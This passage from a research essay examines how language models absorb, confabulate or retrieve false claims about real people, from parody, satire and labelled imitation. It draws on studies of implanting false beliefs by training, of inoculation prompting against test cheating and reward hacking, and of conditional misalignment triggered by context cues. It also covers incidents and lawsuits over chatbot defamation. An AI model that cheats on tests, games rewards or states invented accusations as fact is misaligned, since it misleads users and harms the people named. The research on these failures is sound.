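Familiar fiction is less disruptive than unfamiliar invention, perhaps because a model already connects Bikini Bottom with a cartoon and so doesn't treat the statement as information about real geography. However, the experiment involved no training, and a model that switches to "neither" hasn't accepted anything false. Dies and colleagues also had to guess which statements were familiar, because they couldn't see the models' training data. Still, both this result and the reality tests suggest that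 models cope best with fiction they have met many times as fiction, whereas they have no such exposure to a believable story about a deputy mayor's parking fines.

### Why Hogwarts says little about a deputy mayor

The evidence so far concerns things that do not exist, so the correct answer about whether they are real is the same in every context. A model that links the name "Hogwarts" to fiction can treat every claim about Hogwarts as fictional, including claims absent from its training data. It can do this without tracking the source of each sentence, because novels, reviews and encyclopedia articles all support the same link.

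The names of most real people are associated with factual text. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 texts about a national politician, of which 970 are factual and 30 are satire or fan fiction. When a user asks a plain question about the politician, the model is likely to answer in the factual register. If its weights also contain a claim from one of the 30 other texts, the name does not mark that claim as fiction. The same kind of association that helps the model avoid mistakes about Hogwarts makes the claim more credible here. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) notes that Common Crawl contains many articles from large English-language newspapers, which fits the assumption that well-known people appear mostly in factual text but does not measure how often they do.

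To do better, the model has to attach the label to the individual claim. It has to learn that Orrevik is real and is deputy mayor, but that the sale of the lighthouse comes from a joke, even though all three claims may appear in the same article. Other texts may supply that label for a politician's best-known caricatures by discussing them as jokes, much as encyclopedias describe Hogwarts as fictional. But a minor detail in a forgettable sketch gets no such commentary.

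A model might instead treat a little-known real person as fictional. If a training set has ten council pages about Orrevik and 200 copies of the lighthouse joke, her name occurs mostly with signs of fiction. Treating her as a character would protect her from the accusation, but the model might also wrongly tell a resident who asks how to contact the deputy mayor that she doesn't exist. The reality tests give little idea of how likely this is, because their real examples include well-known names such as Marie Curie, Airbus and Trondheim, and Nutter and colleagues required the original models to recognise every real thing on their list.

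These tests also could not detect whether a model has absorbed fiction about a real person. The correct answer to "Is Tamsin Orrevik real or fictional?" is "real" both before and after a model absorbs the lighthouse story, so a model could absorb every joke about her and still answer correctly. A suitable test would compare statements about the same person, such as the sale of the lighthouse and a true event that is equally surprising and mentioned equally often in the training data. If the model accepted both at the same rate, it would not be keeping the fiction about her apart from fact, even if it answered questions about Hogwarts correctly.

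## Do labelled impersonations change what a model says about the person?

In the satirical news item, a narrator reports that Tamsin Orrevik sold the Port Ennick lighthouse. The parody post, "Yes, I sold the lighthouse", has no narrator, and "I" refers to Orrevik only because her name is on the account. In the account label, "Tamsin Orrevik (parody)", the name connects the words to her and "parody" marks them as an imitation. Removing only the word "parody" from a dataset is therefore worse for her than removing the whole label, because the post then reads as her own admission.

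Writing an imitation in the first person could also make it safer than a false report. Developers train chat models to answer as an assistant, and users often ask that assistant to play somebody else. If training on parody posts changes only how a model plays Orrevik, its answers about her as the assistant should stay the same. The closest test of this idea used false claims about topics like cakes and gravity, not imitations of people, and it fully succeeded only in chats.

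### An instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found that plain warnings did little to stop a model from believing plausible false claims. They also trained a model on invented chats that supported a false claim. Each chat began with a system prompt that contained the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction that the model "must pretend as if these facts are true". After training, they removed the prompt and asked their usual questions. The model did not believe the claims in any of the four plausibility groups.

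A similar instruction at the top of a document worked less well. It prevented belief in the egregious claims but only reduced belief in the more plausible ones. The reduction was substantial on a test in which the model is given the true and false accounts together and picks the more likely one.

Full protection against the false claims required both the chat format and the instruction. Without the instruction, chats implanted false claims about as well as documents did, provided the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Plain warnings inside chats helped only with egregious claims.

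A transcript of a chatbot instructed to play Orrevik resembles the successful condition. A parody post from the web is a document, so it is closer to the weaker one. Unlike the wording in both versions of the test, the label "parody" also does not instruct the model to play a part or specify in advance what Orrevik will claim to have done.

Slocum and colleagues also found a way to tell pretence from belief. They told a model not trained on the false documents to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Models trained on the documents mostly kept giving the false answer when told to scrutinise theirs. The same check would help with a chatbot that says Orrevik sold the lighthouse, since a model that keeps its answer under scrutiny is unlikely to be still playing a role.

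### Why a role might protect the person

Slocum and colleagues hypothesize that the instruction causes training to change a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves the part that gives truthful answers unchanged. They inferred this from the model's answers and did not locate either part in the network.

The loss account offers a simpler explanation, that a prompt containing the story left the model little to learn. Some belief remained with the documents, even though their instruction also came with a summary of the story. But chat models have much more practice following system prompts than obeying an instruction at the top of an article, so the false claims may have been more surprising in the documents. Comparing the loss in the two formats at the start of training would test this.

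Asking the model to pretend again later, without repeating the story, could distinguish the two explanations. The model should supply details of the story from memory if training changed a role the model plays, but hardly any if there was little to learn.

### Inoculation prompting

Researchers have studied the same idea more thoroughly with behaviour than with facts. In inoculation prompting, they put an instruction to show an unwanted trait before the training examples and leave it out after training, as in the earlier experiment with answers in Spanish and capital letters. Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. Only the Spanish half carried the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". After training, the model reliably answered in French, having learned the half without the instruction as its normal behaviour. One would want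 the same result from a training set that mixes labelled imitations with ordinary text.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on four other problems, including code that cheats on tests and toxic replies on Reddit. Instructions unrelated to the problem worked much worse than relevant ones. As the loss account predicts, instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally protected against it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

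A Qwen 2 base model fits this pattern less well. None of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, but they still reduced the cheating that the model learned. In another task, where models learned to agree with a user's solution to a maths problem, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Labels such as "parody", "imitation" and "not the real deputy mayor" may therefore differ in their effect on training.

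A member of the Wichers project explained the method differently in a comment on the project's announcement. They said the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples do, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating persona. On this view, the role is already strong enough that training leaves it unchanged, so it does not absorb the update.

### Does any fixed text have the same effect?

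Some of the protection may come from the presence of the instruction rather than its content. A model trained with the same text before every example of a behaviour can learn to show that behaviour only after that text, so the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the text for testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran experiments from both inoculation papers and found this effect in several of them. For example, an irrelevant prompt about a chess player partly prevented general misbehaviour in a model trained on bad medical advice. But in the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more. Each result also came from a single training run.

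The instruction to pretend was also present throughout training and absent from the test, so this effect could explain part of its success. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same was true of the plain warnings, which did little against plausible claims. The comparison is imperfect, since those warnings were in the user's message or the assistant's reply, not in the system prompt. The evidence that a prompt's meaning matters is better for behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut misbehaviour from about 7 percent to 0.2–0.3 percent in models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that relevant prompts did more than placebo prompts.

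When Riché and Warncke replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, the wanted traits often recovered, but in most setups the unwanted ones also came back to some degree. This complicates the earlier suggestion that warnings should vary in wording. Labels on real parody accounts vary a lot. Such variety may help a model learn what a label means, but it also removes the fixed pattern that ties a behaviour to its context.

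### When the role leaks

A behaviour that a model shows only in one context can return when a prompt resembles that context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" It did so 4.3 percent of the time when they added "in the maritime industry", and 8.7 percent of the time when the prompt included a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

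They found the same weakness in inoculation prompting. One of their datasets used a Hitler persona, which makes it the closest of them to an imitation of a real person. Models trained on it with an inoculation prompt passed the standard tests, but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues also found that "You write secure code" could bring out misbehaviour in a model they had inoculated while training it on *insecure* code. These results concern general misbehaviour, so they don't show whether a persona also changes what the model says Hitler said.

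The most obvious cue for an imitation of Orrevik is her name, which appears in every ordinary question about her. If her name alone can make the model resume the role, the label will not protect her. The pretend experiment is encouraging because a question about baking a cake also shared its subject with the training chats, yet the model did not repeat the false temperature. Requests that look more like the imitation are a greater risk. A user who asks for a speech in Orrevik's voice might get the lighthouse confession, and an invented quotation from that speech could end up in a news article.

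### Knowing in advance that an account is a parody

People who know that an account is a parody do not need a label on every post. A model could also learn that the account is a parody from an encyclopedia article about it, but the experiment by Jose and Stastny gives some reason to doubt that this would protect the impersonated person as well as a label on each post.

They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then rewarded it for solving 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Despite the documents, the cheating it learned spread into other misbehaviour, and it scored worse than a model without them on all ten parts of the misbehaviour measure. An instruction in the coding prompts did prevent the spread. The documents are roughly like the encyclopedia article, and the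 instruction is roughly like the word "parody" on each post.

The comparison is less close than it seems, because "this account is a parody" is new information, and synthetic documents seem better at creating associations than at overriding them. Jose and Stastny tested this with about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their results. A model trained on these documents that then learned to cheat began to judge actions by their results when reasoning about ethical questions.

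Earlier knowledge may also have more effect if something in the training text triggers it, as the prompt "You are Bob" did for Spanish. But Tan and colleagues found that a similar prompt about Alice, an assistant who writes in capitals, had a clearly weaker effect than the full instruction. The name of a well-known parody account might therefore work as a label, but not reliably.

### Where the comparison with traits breaks down

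Training can make either a trait or a false claim more likely everywhere or only in a certain context. For both, a prompt that already makes the training text likely should reduce how much the model changes in other contexts. Beyond this similarity, evidence about traits such as writing in Spanish or in capital letters is a poor guide to how models learn accusations.

A five-word instruction is enough to make a capable model answer in Spanish, but a model can't work out the particular joke from a label such as "parody". The instruction to pretend avoided this problem by including the whole story first, which labels on real impersonations seldom do.

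Removing an unwanted trait also usually leaves something acceptable in its place, such as English, but a model that drops a false claim still needs a true answer for users who ask about it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used inoculation prompts to make models agree less with users' wrong answers to a maths problem. With the prompts placed after the user's message, agreement fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one in less than 0.6 percent of cases. Mostly they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or kept the user's wrong answer or reasoning while appearing to disagree. Orrevik would certainly prefer a refusal to an accusation, but a refusal would not tell somebody who has heard the rumour that it began as a joke.

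Imitations can also teach an opinion, which is something between a trait and a fact. Suppose hundreds of parody posts show Orrevik complaining about sailors. A model could be unable to reproduce any of these posts and still answer, when asked, that she dislikes sailors. A test that searches the model's answers for sentences from the training data would miss this.

### An experiment on invented quotations

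A direct test would be to train models on invented quotations attributed to real people who have agreed to take part. The people need to be real because a model may already have information about them, which could either counteract an invented quotation or make it more convincing. The quotations should be harmless, such as a strong opinion about ferry timetables. The volunteers should approve each one, and the researchers should keep the trained models private.

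Forty volunteers with modest public records and twelve quotations each would be a reasonable start. The researchers would first measure how plausible the model finds each quotation, as Slocum and colleagues did with their claims, and choose quotations that vary in plausibility. Each training run would leave out a different third of the quotations. The model's answers about the omitted quotations would show how often it accepts a quotation it has never read.

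The rest would appear in many wordings, as both chats and documents, mixed with ordinary text. Each combination of format and opening text would need its own model and several training runs.

| Opening text | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| The person's name only | How much the model absorbs without a label |
| The name and an unrelated sentence | Whether any fixed text protects |
| The name and "parody" | Whether a realistic label protects |
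| An instruction to play the person | Whether a role is enough |
| The name and a summary of the quotation | Whether making the text less surprising is enough |
| The instruction and the summary | Whether the "pretend" result extends to people |

A further set of models would train on the same quotations as reported speech ("she said that…"), to compare imitation with false reports.

After training, the researchers would remove the opening text and test each model in new conversations. They would ask whether the person said the words, who said them, and what their source is. They would repeat the questions with the claim paraphrased in the third person, then ask for the person's views on related subjects. They would also request a short biography and check every quotation in it, to see whether the training makes a model invent new quotations outside the role. Finally, they would ask for a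 speech in the person's voice, to see what the model still says in the role.

A test would need more than one form of question. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give false answers about 11 subjects, and it did so on all 55 ordinary prompts. But when they reversed the question, it gave the true answer for 10 of the 11, and when they asked it to judge the false statements, it rejected all 11. A model trained on "I sold the lighthouse" might similarly repeat the line in Orrevik's voice but deny that she sold anything.

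The scoring should distinguish stating a claim from reporting its source. Sutradhar and Roger did this for false facts placed in a prompt. Their original model often went along with such a fact, but almost always named the prompt as its source. They wanted to implant beliefs, so they counted those answers as failures. For labelled impersonations, an answer such as "that line comes from a parody account" would be the best possible result.

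For each condition, absorption could then be measured as

A = share of trained quotations stated as genuine − share of untrained quotations stated as genuine

and the protection from a label as

protection = 1 − A(label) / A(name only)

Suppose, for example, that a model states 60 percent of the trained quotations as genuine when the training texts carry only the person's name, and 25 percent when they are also labelled "parody". If it states 5 percent of the untrained quotations as genuine in both cases, absorption (A), the difference between the trained and untrained rates, falls from 55 to 20 points, so the label prevents 64 percent of it. If an unrelated sentence in place of the label lowered the 60 percent to 45, absorption would fall to 40 points, a 27 percent reduction. Less than half of the label's apparent effect would then come from adding a fixed piece of text, regardless of what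 it said.

The experiment could also help decide between the two explanations of the pretend result. If the role absorbs the training update, telling the model to play the person should protect them even without a summary, and the speech in their voice should contain the trained quotations. If the protection comes from making the text less surprising, the summary should work without a role, and the speech should contain few of those quotations.

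## Where do chatbots' false statements about real people come from?

Researchers choose what a model reads in an experiment, but the evidence from a real incident is often little more than a screenshot and a few links, which makes it hard to tell whether a false statement came from absorption, confabulation or a retrieval error. If a web page contains the claim, or details it could have been built from, a retrieval error is more likely, especially if the chatbot's answer links to that page.

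The best-documented incidents are retrieval errors. Several lawsuits describe what look like confabulations, and none of the incidents below comes with evidence of absorption.

### Satire served as fact

In May 2024, Google was introducing AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes from web pages, shown above the ordinary search results. When users asked how many rocks they should eat, the Overview recommended at least one small rock per day and attributed the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley. The Journal (2024) reported that the Overview cited a website called ResFrac, which had copied the text from The Onion, an American satirical site. The Overview also included advice from a fictional doctor. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reported that the wording about rocks almost exactly matched an Onion headline from 2021.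 It also described an Overview that answered "black" to a question about the color of the CIA's highlighters, which was an Onion joke from 2005.

The evidence for retrieval error in the rock case is unusually good because there is a link, a close match in wording and an explanation from the company. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the launch, Google blamed its handling of satire and a "data void", meaning that hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks to eat. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* quotes another detail from the post, that a geological software site had republished the joke. The joke looks much more serious there than on The Onion, where the site's name marks it as satire.

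Little has been written online about most people, including Tamsin Orrevik, so a search about the sale of her town's lighthouse may find only the joke.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found satire in a chatbot's answer about a named person, which a data void can't explain. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether they separated opinion from fact and whether they added a slant of their own.

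On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that, according to Radio France, he allegedly had, and supported this with lines from "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. It named the segment but did not mention that it was satire. It also changed the wording of the line it quoted, and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. Plenty of serious coverage of Musk's gesture was available, but the request for Radio France material may have pushed Gemini towards the segment.

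The link was wrong, so it doesn't show that Gemini retrieved the segment, but other evidence suggests it did. Gemini gave the segment's title and came close to its wording, and the gesture dated from January 2025, less than five months earlier. A model is more likely to have fetched such a recent item than to have learned it in training. The Radio France evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading false information under the broadcaster's name. This is doubly bad for the person in the joke, because the claim is no longer labelled as satire and now carries a news organisation's reputation.

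Across the study, 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent). Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, and the other three chatbots in 30 to 37 percent. An answer could count towards the 45 percent because of bad links alone, even if every statement in it was true. The accuracy figure is more relevant here, but it covers errors on every subject, from death tolls to tariffs, and not only false statements about people. The raters also worked for the organisations whose material the chatbots were using, which may have made them strict. The study tested models from mid-2025, which have since been replaced. Among the answers rated by the BBC, the share with significant problems had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent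 in about six months.

### The wrong person

A chatbot can also produce a false accusation from pages that are true. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert and adjunct professor, shares a surname with Jeffrey Battle, whose first name is spelled differently and who has a terrorism-related conviction. In Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how Microsoft's Bing combined the two. Its answer introduced the professor correctly, then continued with "Battle, however," and the other man's conviction. An ordinary list of search results would have shown separate stories about the two men, and a reader might have noticed the difference.

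The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a concert cancelled because of the same kind of mistake. In December 2025, the leaders of the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled his show after reading online, falsely, that he had been convicted of sexual offences. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's summary had blended his biography with that of another man with the same last name. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported that MacIsaac said the content came from online articles about this man, and that Google had apologised. He has since sued Google, and Search Engine Journal reports that the summary no longer appears.

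In both cases, the false details are true of someone else with nearly the same name. This makes confabulation unlikely, because a model that was guessing would have to match another man's record by chance. It is weaker evidence against absorption, because a model could in principle also confuse two namesakes during training. Ruling that out would require checking the fetched pages or testing the model with search off.

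The user's question can make such a mix-up more likely. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to people searching for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond. When people searched with that word, an AI Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, a court found that the Overview had confused the publishers with other companies. A search for "scam" mostly finds pages about scams, so the accusation was already in the material the model drew on.

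Sometimes a chatbot identifies the right person and the right record but misdescribes the record. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* covers two suits from June 2026 over answers by Google's AI and xAI's Grok. The plaintiff had been in a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission under provisions that do not require intent to defraud. Grok's answer cited the commission "and a federal court ruling". Volokh thinks the reference to the commission is true and the reference to a court ruling is apparently wrong.

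### James Keene and the prisoner in Butner

James Keene's allegations against Google may be another case of mistaken identity, though the two men do not share a name. In 1996, a court sentenced Keene to ten years in prison for a marijuana conspiracy. The FBI offered to free him if he befriended another prisoner, Larry Hall, and got information that would help defeat Hall's appeal. Hall is a convicted kidnapper whom investigators suspect of dozens of murders. Keene succeeded and went free after 17 months. He later wrote a memoir, which Apple TV dramatised as *Black Bird* in 2022.

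Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the statements that Keene attributes to AI Overviews in his amended complaint of 14 October 2026. The complaint's allegations have not been proven.

| Date | What Keene alleges an AI Overview stated about him |
|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | That he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia"; later, that this was for murdering three women |
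| 15 June 2026 | "He is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina" |
| 8 July 2026 | That he was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | That he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September 2026 | That his 1996 sentence was for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

Hall, not Keene, is serving life without parole in Butner. An online biography of Keene contains the June 2026 sentence word for word, but the sentence before it is about Hall, so "he" means Hall. A system that took the sentence without the one before it, or assumed that "he" must be the subject of the page, would make this mistake. If the biography already had this wording in June 2026, a retrieval error is by far the best explanation. Such an error would also explain why the life sentence appeared in answers more than a year apart, and why one answer attributed it to a source that,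 according to Keene, made no such claim about him.

The drama may have played no part in this, since Hall's sentence is public record and factual pages about Keene mention it. The memoir and the series may still have contributed indirectly, because they are a large part of why so many pages discuss the two men together.

The statements about guns and kingpins are harder to trace. Keene denies ever selling guns, and these details do not match Hall either. They could come from a retelling of the series, an exaggerated profile, or a model embellishing a real drug conviction. The wording alone is not enough to tell which, so the statements in Keene's complaint may well come from more than one source.

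### Claims that no linked page contains

A link in an answer is poor evidence that the claim came from the linked page. The company behind Wolf River Electric and four of its officers sued Google over an AI Overview stating that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the business. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the plaintiffs say the Overview cited numerous sources, none of which reported such a lawsuit. The activist Robby Starbuck goes further, accusing Google's systems of inventing a criminal record and a shooting for him and of citing invented sources, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

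Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a similar case from 2023, in which a journalist using ChatGPT got the answer that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

These look like confabulations. Volokh writes in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* that such suits usually allege that the AI composed the claim itself rather than repeating false web pages. But plaintiffs see only the output, so they can show that the linked pages lack the claim, but not that every page the system fetched or every text in its training data lacks it. Of these three cases, the invented sources in Starbuck's would be the best evidence of confabulation, since a system that makes up its references is probably making up the content too.

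### Why models guess about people

A paper on hallucination by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gives a statistical reason why models make up facts, with people's birthdays as its main example.

The argument starts from an easier task than answering, which is telling true statements from false ones. A model can sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones by the probability it assigns to each. If it often sorts them wrongly, it must also often produce false statements, at a rate at least roughly twice that of its sorting mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if a person isn't in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

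How often will that happen? A method due to Alan Turing gives an estimate. Count the statements in the training data that are the only one on their subject, and divide by the total number of statements. This share, the singleton rate, is approximately the chance that the next question will be about somebody the data never covered. If a fifth of the statements so far were one-offs, there must be many more people out there whom the data missed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the result, and the newer paper extends it to models that can answer "I don't know". With high probability,

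error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. In a calibrated model, answers that it gives a probability of 30 percent are right about 30 percent of the time.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 0.20. The next two terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, which leaves

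0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

If users ask about the same mix of people as the training data covers, a well-calibrated model will therefore get at least about 18 percent of birthdays wrong, even though all 100 million statements are true. The number of people mentioned once indicates how many others are missing from the data. The model won't necessarily get the people mentioned once wrong, because it could memorise their birthdays.

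The result is about models fresh from pretraining. Accusations also differ from birthdays because hardly anyone has embezzled from a foundation, so a model that always answered no would nearly always be right. For yes-or-no questions, where W is 1, the formula sets no minimum error rate. A guess about a crime becomes likely when the prompt assumes the crime happened. If a user asks what a politician's scandal was about, or who the defendant in a lawsuit is, the model has to supply a specific detail, much as it does for a birthday. This is an inference from the theory, which the paper does not test on accusations.

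Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. The researchers argue that standard tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to announce the threshold t in the question. A model that is right with probability c then expects a score of

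c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" always scores zero, so without a penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth making. A confidence threshold of 0.9 seems low, if anything, for an accusation against a named person. The researchers consider penalties that match the real harm of each error ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the application and the user.

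Chatbots seem to have become more willing to answer. In EBU's study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. EBU also cites a count by NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, in which chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. NewsGuard links the change to live web search. With search, a model can find information about almost anybody. This removes one reason to guess, but the model's only source may be an unreliable page.

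### Invented quotations

Quotations are a good place to look for these errors because they can be checked against what the person said. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU's study that contained direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with them. The figure was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which quoted least.

When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham went on strike, the answer contained two kinds of error. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it gave a statement by a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find anywhere, which suggests confabulation. It also quoted Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, from a BBC article that it cited, but changed her "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and "no mitigation" to "without any compensation". This is a retrieval error, in which the system had the right words and rewrote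 them. The new wording keeps Graham's meaning and would be acceptable in a summary, but the quotation marks wrongly present it as her exact words.

Chatbots also misattribute and alter quotations. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. In another answer, it quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said that it was "a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had shortened this to a remark about a "stupid" trade war. The Radio-Canada evaluator thought ChatGPT had probably built its quotation from these shortened versions.

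Invented quotations can appear in published articles as well as in chats. In Thompson Coburn's *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You* (2026), a lawyer describes finding an article about a celebrity libel case that quoted him saying something he had never said. The quotation also misstated a key issue in the case. He was a plausible person to quote because he had handled many libel cases and written a lot about libel. He attributes the quotation to AI. Confabulation would explain it, but nobody has published the prompt or the model's output.

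### When one system's invention becomes another's source

Once such a quotation is online, another chatbot can retrieve it as ordinary news. The same false statement is then a confabulation in the first system and a retrieval error in the second. If developers later train a model on the article, that model could absorb the statement too.

In a 2024 court case, an expert on AI misinformation submitted a declaration that cited a nonexistent paper on deepfakes, supposedly written by J. De Keersmaecker and A. Roets. Volokh wrote on his blog that the paper was a hallucination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024) reports that within a week, a Google search for the citation produced an AI Overview that treated the paper as real.

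If the Overview relied on Volokh's post, this incident is the closest of these to the problem of labelled falsehoods. Volokh named the paper to tell readers that it was fake, and the Overview would have repeated the reference without his warning. But the expert's declaration, which presented the citation as genuine, was another possible source.

### Has anyone traced a false statement to labelled fiction in training data?

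None of these incidents has been traced that far. In the two clearest cases of satire presented as fact, the rocks and the Radio France segment, the joke most likely reached the answer through search. These cases show that a system can lose a satire label while answering a question, but they don't show whether a model loses it in training.

This is weak evidence that absorption is rare, because retrieval errors are much easier to catch. A fetched page leaves a link or a recognisable phrase in the answer. Without these clues, the victim of an absorbed claim would reasonably assume that the chatbot had made it up. Some of the claims now classed as confabulation could therefore come from a forgotten joke or story.

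The joke about the CIA's highlighters is the case most worth a closer look, because the model may have learned it in training. The joke was 19 years old when the Overview repeated it, so it had had time to spread through training data, and The A.V. Club mentions no link. But Overviews draw on search results, so the joke probably came from retrieval. Google could have checked by asking the question again with search switched off and, if the answer was still "black", looking for the joke in the training data.

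## What have courts and regulators decided about false statements by AI?

People who sue over a chatbot's answer don't have to show whether it came from absorption, confabulation or a retrieval error. Courts ask how readers would understand the answer, who received it and whether the company is to blame. OpenAI won a case in Georgia after the judge examined the evidence. Judges in Delaware and Illinois let suits against Google continue without deciding who was right, and a court in Munich ordered Google to stop making certain claims about a publisher. None of these four decisions awarded damages.

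### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation law protects people's reputations against false statements. American states define defamation slightly differently, but a claimant generally has to show four things:

- a statement of fact about the claimant that damages their reputation, as opposed to an opinion or an obvious joke
- publication, which means that the statement reached at least one other person
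- fault, which for a private person is usually negligence, a lack of reasonable care
- harm, which some states presume when the accusation is serious enough

Public figures have a higher burden and must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, as the Delaware judge Meghan Adams explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It doesn't require spite. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This requirement is difficult to apply to chatbots, because normally no employee sees an answer before the user does.

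Suppose a chatbot tells a stranger that Tamsin Orrevik sold the Port Ennick lighthouse. The answer counts as published once someone other than Orrevik reads it. As a deputy mayor, Orrevik would probably have to prove actual malice under American law, meaning that somebody at the company knew the lighthouse story was false, or seriously doubted it, and let the chatbot keep repeating it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

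Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement in an answer to Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand.com. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, calls the case the first of its kind against an AI developer. In January 2024, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County let the suit go ahead without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of that court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, counts three independent reasons for the ruling, which concern what the answer meant, whether OpenAI was at fault and whether Walters was harmed.

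Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that Cason found a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. She relied on warnings that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information and on Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the answer, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him.

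Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. Cason rejected this argument in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. She wrote that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that Walters's rule would make OpenAI liable for any error "no matter the care it took". According to the ABA Journal, she also cited the "extensive steps" OpenAI had taken to warn users, and an expert for OpenAI who described it as the industry leader in trying to reduce errors. Proving negligence would not have been enough for Walters to win, because Cason considered him a public figure, who must prove actual malice, and she found none.

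Cason found that Walters had suffered no actual damage. Walters could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

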